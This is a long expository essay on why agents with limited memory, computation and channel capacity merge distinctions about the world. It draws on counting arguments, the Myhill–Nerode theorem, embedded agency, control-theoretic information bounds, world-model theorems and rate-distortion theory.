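# How limited resources make agents merge distinctions about a complex world

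## What it means for a limited agent to merge distinctions

In artificial intelligence, economics and the study of animal behaviour, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. The surroundings can usually be in far more states than the agent can, so different events often leave the agent in the same state. Computer scientists call this state abstraction, physicists call it coarse-graining, and biologists who study it in animals call it categorisation. The terms differ in emphasis, but each describes a many-to-one mapping from the world to something smaller.

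A household thermostat is about the simplest case. Suppose it switches the heater on when the room falls below 18 °C and off when the room rises above 22 °C. Its two internal states, on and off, record only whether the room was last too cold or too warm. At 20 °C, for example, the heater is on if the room was last too cold and off if it was last too warm. A room that fell to 17 °C a minute ago and a room that has been at 5 °C for a week with a window open both leave the thermostat on, so what it does next cannot depend on which of the two happened.

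### Bounded agents and their partitions

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that covers both the thermostat and large learning systems. A bounded agent has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state, and a policy that turns the current state into an action or into probabilities for several actions. The update rule can use only the current state, the last action and the newest observation, because a finite machine cannot store a record of unlimited length. An internal state is a complete configuration of the agent, so it includes a neural network's learned weights as well as any note of the last few minutes. The agent's size is its number of states, so the thermostat has size two. A full account of a bounded agent would also have to limit how much it can compute and observe, which the number of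 states does not measure.

Counts of states grow quickly, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), took the bit as the unit. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits because they have 2^N joint states. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, so each added bit doubles the number of states. A choice among the 52 playing cards comes to about 5.7 bits, and the thermostat holds exactly one. Papers may give an agent's capacity, meaning how much it can represent, as a number of states, as bits, or as the width of a neural network (the number of units in a layer), and these measures do not convert into one another automatically.

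An agent merges two different situations when both leave it in the same internal state. If its update rule involves no chance, the same later observations will then take it through the same later states. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives an example in which someone sends a prisoner one of three agreed messages by having his coffee arrive hot, tepid or cold. If the cup takes a short while to reach him, the hot coffee has become tepid and only two messages can be told apart. After a long delay every cup is cold, and further cooling can't restore the difference. The prisoner could then learn the message only from a new observation, such as someone telling him what it was.

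Sorting every possible situation by the internal state it produces in an agent puts each situation in exactly one group. Mathematicians call such a grouping a partition. One partition is a coarsening of another if it can be formed only by joining whole groups of the other. Sorting cards by colour is a coarsening of sorting them by suit, since it joins hearts to diamonds and clubs to spades. Sorting them into court cards and number cards is not a coarsening of sorting by suit, because it splits every suit.

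A related idea is ignoring a possibility, which Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, defines by behaviour. Leung's decision maker has M memory states and keeps guessing which of N possible states of the world is the true one. He ignores a state if he never guesses it, whatever he observes. Leung's example is a man on a team who never considers that his own ability might be low, so a run of bad results changes only his opinion of his teammate. Because he never acts on the possibility that he is the weak one, he has in effect merged it with possibilities in which he is able. Leung calls a problem a small world or a big world according to the ratio N/M, so whether an agent's capacity counts as large or small depends on how much there is to learn.

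Identical behaviour, though, is weak evidence of merging. Hoverflies are harmless and edible, and many have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, recount experiments from 1935 in which lab-reared birds that had met a wasp later avoided even fairly crude mimics. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, trained wild great tits on printed models and found that the birds could tell wasps from mimics more wasp-like than any living hoverfly. A bird that avoids a hoverfly may therefore be able to tell it from a wasp but have too little reason to treat it differently. Chittka and Osorio distinguish categorisation, which has definite boundaries, from generalisation, in which an animal extends what it learned about one thing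 to other things it can still tell apart. Only a test that gives the agent a reason to respond differently can show whether it can still make the distinction.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

The word "compression" is used loosely for several different operations. A small decision problem called Tiger, one of the test problems in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026), is enough to show how they differ. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but gives an imperfect hint about where the tiger is. Suppose that the hints are independent and equally reliable, that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start, and that the agent has so far heard left, left, left, right.

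The agent could write the sequence down as "three lefts, one right, in that order". This note is shorter, and the agent can recover the original sequence from it. This is lossless compression, which merges no distinctions. Shannon's example is the telegraph, where the common letter E is a single dot and rare letters such as Q and X have longer signals. This shortens the average message, but different messages still have different signals.

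The agent could instead keep only the balance, two more lefts than rights. It could then no longer distinguish left, left, left, right from right, left, left, left. This is lossy compression, because the original sequence cannbe recovered from the balance. Under the assumptions above, the loss is harmless because the order of the hints has no bearing on where the tiger is. The agent has merged a distinction that does not matter to the task. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, prefers the term "coarse-graining" to "compression" because it draws attention to this grouping of situations into classes, while "compression" suggests only a smaller volume of data.

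*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes a current engineering version. An agent built on a large language model normally rereads its whole history of observations and actions before every step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues replace that history with a compact state, which a short program updates as the agent acts. The state should be sufficient, meaning that the same agent still succeeds at its task, and as close to minimal as possible. The second requirement is necessary because the full history is already sufficient.

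Whether a distinction matters depends on what one wants to preserve. Chittepu and colleagues draw on a classification of abstractions that Lihong Li and colleagues published in 2006. The strictest kind preserves the rewards and dynamics of the environment. A looser kind preserves only the value of each action, and an even looser kind preserves only the action a given policy would choose. Each looser kind permits more merging. Chittepu and colleagues require only that the agent's success rate fall by no more than a set tolerance, even if the agent reaches its goal by different steps. A distinction that is safe to merge under that standard may well be unsafe to merge under a stricter one, or for the same agent with a different task.

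Suppose next that the Tiger agent remembers only that it has heard four hints. It has merged "mostly left" with "mostly right", and this time the difference matters. Each door has an even chance of hiding the tiger, so opening one yields an average of minus 45 points. The agent does best to keep listening, which loses 1 point each time, and never open a door. The loss from treating one situation as another is called distortion, and rate-distortion theory relates the average distortion to the number of bits available.

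In the last case, the agent keeps the distinction but stores it unreliably, which is easily mistaken for merging. Suppose the agent stores "mostly left" or "mostly right" in a memory cell that is wrong one time in five. The cell then reads "left" four times in five after a mostly-left history and one time in five after a mostly-right one. Several such cells with independent errors would make the answer nearly certain. If the agent had merged the two kinds of history, the odds of each reading would be the same after both, and adding more cells would not help.

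Some theories build this graded kind of limit into the definition of the agent. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) defines a bounded agent as an information channel of finite capacity, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to

prior weight × exp(β × value),

where the prior weight stands for habit and β rises with capacity. Take two equally habitual actions whose values differ by one unit. At β = 0.1 the agent picks the better one about 52% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. At β = 0 it acts from habit alone and the values have no influence. At any β above zero a difference in value leaves some trace in behaviour, however faint.

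A claim that limited agents must merge situations exactly needs to specify whether their updates involve chance. An agent with two internal states and a random update rule can have a slightly different probability of entering a given state in each of a thousand situations. The agent is in one of only two states on any single occasion, but an observer could tell the situations apart by watching it over many occasions.

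### Limits on memory, on computation and on the channel

Li lists three bounds on any physical agent: finite memory, finite computation, and finite bandwidth in the channel that connects it to its environment. (His paper also derives the necessity of language and logic from such bounds, but that claim is much more contentious, and the list does not depend on it.) Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a parallel list for people: limited time, computation and communication. The lists do not match item for item. For example, a bird that gets only a brief look at an insect is short of time. In Li's terms, that is partly a limit on the channel, since fewer observations get through, and partly a limit on computation.

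Tiger is again an example of limited memory. Nixon points out that a controller with one internal state and a fixed rule cannot listen and then open a door. It is in the same state before and after listening, so it must do the same thing both times. It needs either a second state or access to a clock. The language-model agent has the same problem on a larger scale when its history is longer than the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process at once.

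For computation, consider a generator that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that look random. Anyone with unlimited time could discover the pattern by trying every seed. But a 128-bit seed has 2^128 possible values, and if the generator is sound, an observer with a realistic computing budget has no better method and must treat the string as random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) splits the information in data into a structured part and a random part, with the dividing line set by the observer's computing budget. Strictly speaking, an observer who has the whole string in memory has not merged it with a truly random one, since the two strings leave different contents in memory, but the observer can't use the difference within its computing budget. Nixon's definition is based on use instead of storage. Two histories count as the same for a family of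 controllers when every controller in the family would face the same probabilities of future observations after either one. His families are limited in memory and in how far ahead they run, but one could apply the same test to a family with a limited computing budget.

The channel can remove a difference before the agent can store it or compute with it. A two-armed semaphore with eight positions for each arm can show 64 combinations. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* notes that an observer far away cannot tell which arm is which, and so can distinguish only 36. More memory or a faster brain would not restore the other 28 to this observer, though a telescope might. A channel also limits how much information can get through each second. Shannon calculates that a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol, so at ten symbols a second it can send at most 50 bits a second.

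### Three questions

Everyday experience suggests that limited capacity forces an agent to merge distinctions. So does the big world hypothesis, the idea behind *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) that an agent embedded in its environment always has less capacity than that environment. But the cases above show how much the answer could depend on details. An agent might have to merge some distinctions but never any that matter, or it might blur its distinctions without fully losing any.

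If there is such a pressure, it isn't clear how added capacity relaxes it. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, but this doesn't determine how much better the agent does at its task. Performance might improve steadily, or in jumps as the agent becomes able to make particular distinctions. The agent might also use the new capacity for something irrelevant.

An agent that keeps fewer distinctions than another may still keep some that the other lacks. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with an exercise about a farmer who can tell eight breeds of chick apart but cannot sex them, and his wife, who can sex them but knows nothing of breeds. He distinguishes eight classes, or 3 bits, and she distinguishes two, or 1 bit. She merges breeds that he separates, but she also separates males from females of the same breed, which he cannot do. Her partition is therefore not a coarsening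 of his, and together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes. For a smaller agent's partition to be a coarsening of a larger agent's, there must be some further reason, such as a shared task or a shared way of learning.

Some kinds of evidence on these questions support stronger conclusions than others. A proof covers every agent that satisfies its assumptions, but researchers can't apply it to a real system until they have checked that the assumptions fit. Mathematical models of learners with a fixed number of memory states can identify the best use of a small memory, though an actual learner may not find it. In a controlled experiment, researchers train neural networks that differ only in capacity, so they can attribute a difference in merging to capacity, at least for similar networks and data. Comparisons between existing models, or between species, deal with agents people care about,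 but size usually varies along with training data, design or evolutionary history, and a smaller agent may merge more because of any of these differences.

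## Counting proofs of what finite memory must merge

The simplest proof that a limited agent must merge situations only requires counting. An agent with a 10-bit memory has 2^10 = 1,024 internal states. Suppose it observes a stream of 0s and 1s. After 10 observations there are 1,024 possible histories, and the agent could in principle keep a separate state for each. After 11 there are 2,048, so at least two histories must leave it in the same state. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle, because if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. After 20 observations there are 1,048,576 histories, so at least one state must represent 1,024 or more of them.

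An agent with 1,024 states that keeps all the ten-step histories apart still merges some situations. Each of the 1,023 shorter histories, from the empty one to those with nine observations, leaves it in the same state as one of the ten-step histories. So it can't always tell from its state how long it has been running. Keeping track of that would take more states.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, deterministic updates, and more possible histories than states. It does not depend on the hardware or on how the agent learns. The assumption about histories can fail because Abel and colleagues count only realizable histories, those with a nonzero probability of occurring when a particular agent acts in a particular environment. For example, if the observations always alternate between 0 and 1, there is only one history of each length, so two histories of the same length never have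 to share a state.

Abel and colleagues also consider only deterministic updates, and they acknowledge that random updates can do more. But a slightly different count covers both. Suppose someone has to guess from the agent's state which of N equally likely histories occurred. M states allow at most M different guesses, each naming a history with probability 1/N. The guesser is therefore right at most M/N of the time, however the agent picks its states. For 1,024 states and 2,048 histories, that limit is 50%.

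### Memory that holds a real number

One objection is that a memory need not consist of bits. An agent could instead store a single real number x, which starts at 0, and replace it with (x + b)/2 after each observation b, where b is 0 or 1. The newest observation then contributes 1/2 to x if it was a 1, the one before it contributes 1/4, and so on. The binary digits of x after the point are therefore the whole history, newest first. No two histories of the same length give the same x, however long they are, so the counting argument does not apply to this agent.

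It escapes only if x has unlimited precision. If the memory keeps just the first ten binary digits, the agent retains its ten most recent observations, loses the eleventh, and has only 1,024 possible states. All digital computers have limited precision. A 32-bit number can take at most about 4.3 billion values, and Abel and colleagues treat the inability to handle infinitely precise numbers as part of what makes an agent bounded.

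Noise limits how much an analogue memory can store, even though its values aren't rounded to a fixed number of digits. By Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise, a stored value whose variance is a million times that of the noise can carry only about 10 bits. As with the unreliable memory cell in the Tiger problem, noise limits how many histories an agent can reliably tell apart, and therefore how accurate the agent can be, but it doesn't merge histories exactly.

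### When sharing a state is harmless

The pigeonhole argument shows that some histories must share a state, but not which ones or whether sharing causes wrong answers. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, answers both questions for tasks with a definite right answer after every history. Two histories are equivalent if they require the same answer now and after any further observations added to both. According to the theorem, the smallest deterministic agent that always answers correctly has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories.

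If two histories are not equivalent, some continuation requires different answers after them. An agent that is in the same state after both histories gives the same answer both times, so it is wrong at least once. Every class of equivalent histories therefore needs its own state. One state per class is also enough, because equivalent histories remain equivalent after the same new observation, so the agent can work out the next class from the current class and the observation.

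Suppose between zero and seven people enter a room, one at a time, and an agent at the door must report how many went in. The eight possible answers form eight classes, so the agent needs eight states, or 3 bits. If it has only four states and the eight counts are equally likely, it can be right at most 4/8 = 50% of the time. If it only has to report whether the count is odd, there are two classes and two states are enough. The agent switches states each time someone enters, so it merges 0, 2, 4 and 6 without making a mistake.

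A four-state agent can reach the 50% limit in more than one way. It could count up to three and then stop, which merges 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Or it could count up to three and start again from zero, which merges 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 7. Both agents report the number correctly for half of the counts. But if asked whether the count is odd, the agent that starts again is always right, while the one that stops can be right for at most six of the eight counts. The number of states limits how many groups an agent can have, but does not determine which situations go into each group.

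Two histories may also need separate memory states even when they require the same answer now, because the same later events can make their answers differ. Suppose the agent has to report whether the number of people who have entered is divisible by four. The right answer is "no" after either one or two people have entered. But if two more people enter, the counts become three and four, and the answers differ. The agent needs four states to answer this yes-or-no question.

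Some tasks have infinitely many classes. One example is reporting when the room is empty, if people can leave as well as enter and there is no limit on how many it can hold. Each number of occupants needs its own state, because each takes a different number of departures to empty the room. No agent with finite memory can always get this right. A 10-bit agent must fail for some number of occupants, though that number may never occur in practice.

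This form of the theorem requires a definite right answer, which problems like Tiger lack. Nixon's test extends the same idea to uncertain worlds by comparing the probabilities of future observations after two histories.

Abel and colleagues apply a similar reduction to the agent instead of the task. They define an agent's minimal size as the fewest states that would reproduce its behaviour in every future that can still occur, and they say its behaviour has converged once that number can no longer fall. A network with billions of weights has a minimal size of one if it has settled on always opening the left door. An agent's capacity therefore limits how many distinctions it can use, but it may use far fewer.

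### Agents that are part of their world

All this matters only if the world contains more relevant distinctions than the agent has states. One reason to expect this is that a physical agent is part of the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, sees it only on a screen, and can hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

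This undermines the standard Bayesian account of learning, in which an agent starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. Emmy can't store even one true, complete hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI, so it could not exist inside any of those environments.

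The argument behind Emmy's predicament relies on counting states. Suppose the agent has M states and the rest of the world has R. If the two can vary independently, the whole world has M × R states, so the agent can't have a separate state for each unless R is 1. Except in that case, an agent inside the world can't have a complete picture that includes itself. But it can have a separate state for every state of the rest of the world as long as M is at least R. It must merge situations outside itself only if the rest of the world has more states than the agent.

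Javed and Sutton proposed that premise in 2024 as the big world hypothesis. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "small agent, big world", in which the agent can't store all the information the world offers. Faster computers may not remove this limit. One reason, reported in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction delivers four times as many pixels, so the agent's task grows along with its memory.

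The hypothesis concerns the problems agents typically face, and it is false for some of them. Noughts and crosses has at most 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill its nine squares, so a 15-bit memory has more states than the game. The hypothesis seems much more plausible for a robot in a city, but it is still an empirical claim.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski and colleagues, December 2025) proves a version of it for one class of worlds. These worlds can carry out any computation, and each small piece changes according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite pattern of cells that exchanges information with its surroundings across its boundary, so it has finitely many states.

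Lewandowski and colleagues prove that there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that such an agent cannot produce. For example, if its input stays constant, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so it can't produce a pattern whose period is longer than its number of states. The environment doesn't have this limit because it can run programs whose memory keeps growing. Enlarging the agent loosens the constraint but never removes it, because the constraint comes from the agent's position inside the environment.

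The theorem assumes a world of unlimited size, and ours may not be. It also guarantees only that some behaviour is out of reach, and that behaviour might be useless. Lewandowski and colleagues add two limits that make an agent lose detail in space and time, however much memory it has. The agent has a minimum size, so it can't read or write arbitrarily small parts of its environment. One step of the agent may also take several steps of the environment, so it misses some of what happens in between.

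In the same paper, Lewandowski and colleagues define interactivity as, roughly, how much an agent's past behaviour helps to shorten a description of its future behaviour. They prove upper and lower bounds on the highest achievable interactivity, both of which rise with capacity. In their experiments, wider and deeper linear networks sustained more interactivity, but the nonlinear networks they tested failed to sustain it. A given learning method therefore may not use capacity that an ideal agent could.

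Emmy could also write things down. A 10-bit agent with a 1,000-bit notebook forms a joint system with 2^1,010 states, enough to separate all binary histories of exactly 1,010 observations. With an unlimited notebook, the agent could even keep track of the room that has no limit on its occupants, since a finite controller with an unlimited tape is a Turing machine. So an argument about the agent's internal states alone does not show that information is lost for good.

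The count still applies to the agent and any real notebook taken together, because the combined system is also finite. The agent must also get the information back through its channel. At 50 bits a second, the speed of Shannon's teletype, reading 1,000 bits takes 20 seconds, and the world may well have changed by then. If two histories leave different notes in the notebook but the same state in the agent, the agent can't respond differently to them until it has read the relevant page.

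### Distinctions that control requires

Other proofs assume that an agent succeeds and derive which distinctions it must have kept to succeed. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published one of the earliest in 2000, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and gave a fuller proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They measure control by how much it reduces entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. When N outcomes are equally likely, the entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of N.

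Suppose a token is equally likely to be at any of eight positions around a circle, so its entropy is 3 bits. A controller tries to bring the token to position 0 by rotating the circle zero to seven places. A blind controller, which has no information about the token, cannot reduce the entropy, because the token is still equally likely to be anywhere after any rotation. A controller that knows the position can reduce the entropy to zero.

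For the general case, let X be the state of the world beforehand, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|C) is the average entropy that remains once one knows the action. The difference between them is the mutual information I(X;C), which measures how much the action reveals about the state. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any single fixed action could produce from any starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd prove that

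H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

When the controller chooses a particular action c, it does exactly what a blind controller that always chose c would do, so on those occasions it can lower the entropy by at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − B, and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound.

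Each bit of control beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the world. Memory limits control because a controller that acts according to which of M internal states it is in can have at most log2 M bits of information about X. With four states it has at most 2 bits, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the token remains. For instance, its state might identify only which pair of neighbouring positions the token is in, and the controller could then at best move that pair to positions 0 and 1.

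Touchette and Lloyd show with a still smaller example that a controller can reach the bound. The world is a single bit, which the controller may either flip or leave alone. If both values are equally likely and the controller's sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the sensor provides about 0.53 bits of information. A controller that acts on the reading removes the same amount of entropy.

The theorem does not show that a controller needs information when the system settles into a predictable state by itself. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so B is large and the controller may need no information at all. B also covers every possible starting distribution, so a controller can outperform the best blind one from its actual starting distribution without exceeding B. In that case, the theorem does not establish that the controller has any information. A controller can also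 remove all the uncertainty and still fail at its task, for example by always leaving the token at position 5.

The bound also covers only one step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak", because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex costs, so such results are not limited to entropy.

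Even so, the one-step bound limits an agent that must act continually. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. If even the available setting that amplifies small differences least doubles them at every step, a controller needs at least one bit of new information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. To keep the system within an interval of a given width, it must measure the position to within half that width. A coarser measurement would merge positions that soon end up too far apart.

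### Distinctions that general goals require

Touchette and Lloyd's bound is about the present state of the world. An agent may also need to know how the world behaves, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much of this information an optimal policy contains. In an environment with n states and m actions, a deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are m^n policies. If no set of transition probabilities is favoured over another, each policy is the unique optimum in an equal share of the possible environments, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. This holds for any fixed reward that is not the same in every state and any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives n log2 m bits of information about the environment.

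With five states and four actions, this comes to 1,024 policies, or 10 bits. By the pigeonhole argument, an agent with room for only 512 of the policies can be optimal in at most half of the environments, whatever it observes and however well it learns. With 1,000 states, an agent would need 2,000 bits to have room for every policy. An agent that needs only near-optimal reward might manage with far fewer bits, and rate-distortion theory can be used to calculate how many.

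An agent can avoid storing some of this by looking at the world when it needs to. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perceiving and acting. Looking again helps with facts that persist. The tiger stays behind its door, so an agent that has forgotten the earlier hints can listen again. But looking again can't reveal an event that left no trace, or what would follow from an action the agent hasn't taken yet.

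Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents with a wide range of goals need this last kind of knowledge even if they can look as often as they like. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, observes the state fully at every step, and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input.

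A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy. An optimal agent has δ = 0, and an agent with δ = 0.5 may succeed only half as often as the best policy.

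Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that estimates P from the agent's choices alone, and they prove that for n greater than 1

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Over 100 tries of the action, the agent can commit either to at most k successes or to more than k, and it must declare which with its first move. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If P is 0.3, its choice will switch when k is close to 30, so anyone who repeats the question with different values of k can estimate P. The estimate comes from the agent's policy, so the agent doesn't have to report probabilities or contain a separate component that predicts the future.

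For an optimal agent with goals of depth 101 and a P of 0.3, the error is at most about 0.065. At δ = 0.5, it is at most about 0.092. Greater depth can thus make up for a high failure rate, but cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times the depth. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on trained agents. It recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption about competence, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

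The theorem limits which environments an agent can merge. Say P is 0.3 in one environment and 0.5 in another that is otherwise the same, and an agent is optimal in both for goals up to depth 101. The estimate of P from the agent's policy is off by at most about 0.071 in the second environment, so the two estimates must differ, and so must the policies. An agent that ended its training in the same internal state in both environments could not be optimal in both.

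For rare events, the permitted error can exceed P itself. If P is 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.0045, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that agents with limited horizons or some tolerance for failure can manage with a sparser model that covers the common transitions. They also prove that agents that must achieve their goals with their first action need not contain a model at all. Such an agent's choices put no useful limit on any individual transition probability.

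Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random, as long as δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two goals would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices would carry no information about P. Below one half, the estimate still converges on P as the depth grows, but more slowly. At depth 201, with δ = 0.2 and P = 0.3, the guaranteed error is about 0.08 for a random policy and 0.05 for a deterministic one. Cifuentes also proves that for deterministic agents with δ below one half, goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be competent at.

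The second extension is to agents that don't fully observe their environment, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Taking a long time also isn't penalized, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts. Only the first move takes intelligence, and to choose it the agent needs to know P. He notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might also fail if taking longer were penalized. The extension to partial observation therefore seems less relevant to real agents than the extension to random policies.

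These theorems cover only the distinctions that appear in the description of the environment. If that description treats a room as a single state, an agent can satisfy every assumption while merging everything that happens inside the room. Even an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has ten million transition probabilities. Taken at face value, the theorems imply that an agent without the capacity for that much information can't be competent at deep goals in every environment of that size.

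### Worlds with a short description

But ten million probabilities don't necessarily take ten million separate entries in memory. The same physical laws may govern every room, so an agent that has learned them once can work out the rest. The result about optimal policies gives equal weight to every possible set of transition probabilities, and almost none of those sets has a pattern. Li argues that the real world is intelligible because it does have patterns. For example, one can predict how a gas will expand without following each molecule. If the relevant part of the world is this regular, a small agent might merge many distinctions and lose very little.

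It is still an open question how far such regularity goes. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, on which different models come to represent reality in increasingly similar ways. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, training on enough varied data might lead a model towards the function that generates reality, and the agent would have less need to keep deciding what to forget. Counting can't settle this, but it shows that regularity is a substantive assumption. Fewer than one in 1,024 binary strings of any given length has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short descriptions.

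The current situation can require a long description even if the laws have a short one. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a few lines, but a patch of 100 by 100 cells has 2^10,000 possible configurations, and an agent needs to know the current one to predict the patch exactly. Knowing the rules helps only if the agent can also store the starting configuration, or if the features it cares about don't depend on most of the cells. A short description may also be hard to find, as with the digits from a pseudorandom generator.

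Even a well-equipped agent has a reason to merge situations. Li notes that an agent can learn what usually follows a situation only if the situation recurs. Suppose an agent with 100 on/off sensors takes one reading of them all each second for 80 years, and all readings are equally likely and independent. By Li's formula, the chance that it gets the same reading twice is about 2.5 in a trillion. If it sorts the readings into 1,000 equally common groups, each group comes up about 2.5 million times. Even with enough memory to store every reading separately, the agent would have to group them before it could learn anything from their frequencies.

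## Information-theoretic proofs of how error falls as capacity grows

We can prove by counting that an agent with too few states must merge some situations, but we can't calculate how much error this must cause by counting alone. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed in 1959, gives the lowest average error possible with a given number of bits.

Suppose an agent sees a tiger, a lion, a bush or a fern, each equally often. It stores a label and later guesses from the label which of the four it saw. The penalty is 0 for a right guess, 1 for confusing the two animals or the two plants, and 10 for confusing an animal with a plant. The example builds on one in *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2017), where an organism can safely use one representation for tigers and lions but not for tigers and bushes.

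With one label, the agent has to make the same guess every time. If it always guesses "tiger", it pays nothing for tigers, 1 for lions and 10 for each plant, which averages (0 + 1 + 10 + 10)/4 = 5.25. The other guesses do no better. More labels allow the following:

| Labels | Bits | Best grouping | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | all four together | 5.25 |
| 2 | 1 | animals, plants | 0.5 |
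| 3 | 1.58 | one pair together, the other two separate | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | all separate | 0 |

The second label removes about 90% of the loss. With three labels, merging the tiger with the lion gives the same loss as merging the bush with the fern. But if confusing one of these pairs carried a loss of 3 instead of 1, the agent should merge the other pair.

Changing the penalties for mistakes can also change the best grouping more drastically, even when the animals look the same and the agent has the same memory. Suppose the lion is tame, so that mistaking it for a plant has a penalty of 1 and mistaking it for the tiger has a penalty of 10. With two labels, the agent now does best to give the tiger its own label and group the lion with the plants, for an average penalty of 0.5. Separating the animals from the plants would give an average penalty of 2.75.

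### A floor under every mechanism

Let X be what the agent saw and Y its guess. Their mutual information, the same drop in entropy that limits control, can also be written as

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log2 [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of a true state and a guess. The agent with two labels starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and has 1 bit left once it knows whether it saw an animal or a plant, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

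A code is a table that gives the probability of each guess for each true state. The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information that keeps the average cost within a tolerance D:

R(D) = min I(X;Y) over all codes with average cost ≤ D.

One can also read it the other way round, as the lowest average cost D(R) that is possible with R bits.

No agent can do better than the rate-distortion function R(D) allows. Suppose an agent has M memory states and an average distortion of D. It guesses from memory alone, so by the data-processing inequality its guesses can't contain more information about the world than its memory does, which is at most log2 M bits. Guesses with an average distortion of D must contain at least R(D) bits, however the agent arrives at them. Therefore log2 M ≥ R(D). The proof holds whether the memory consists of neurons or transistors, and whether or not its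 updates involve chance. *Subjective Distortion* (2026) sets the same kind of limit for an agent that draws on prior knowledge, its senses and its past rewards, and that limit depends only on the total amount of information.

The proof does not guarantee that an agent with enough bits will do well, because the agent may use a poor code. An agent that can store an average of 1 bit per sighting could record every other sighting exactly and forget the rest, with an average error of about 2.63. The animal-or-plant code uses the same amount of memory and has an average error of 0.5. Finding the best code requires knowing how common each state is and how serious each confusion is, and a real agent usually has to learn both.

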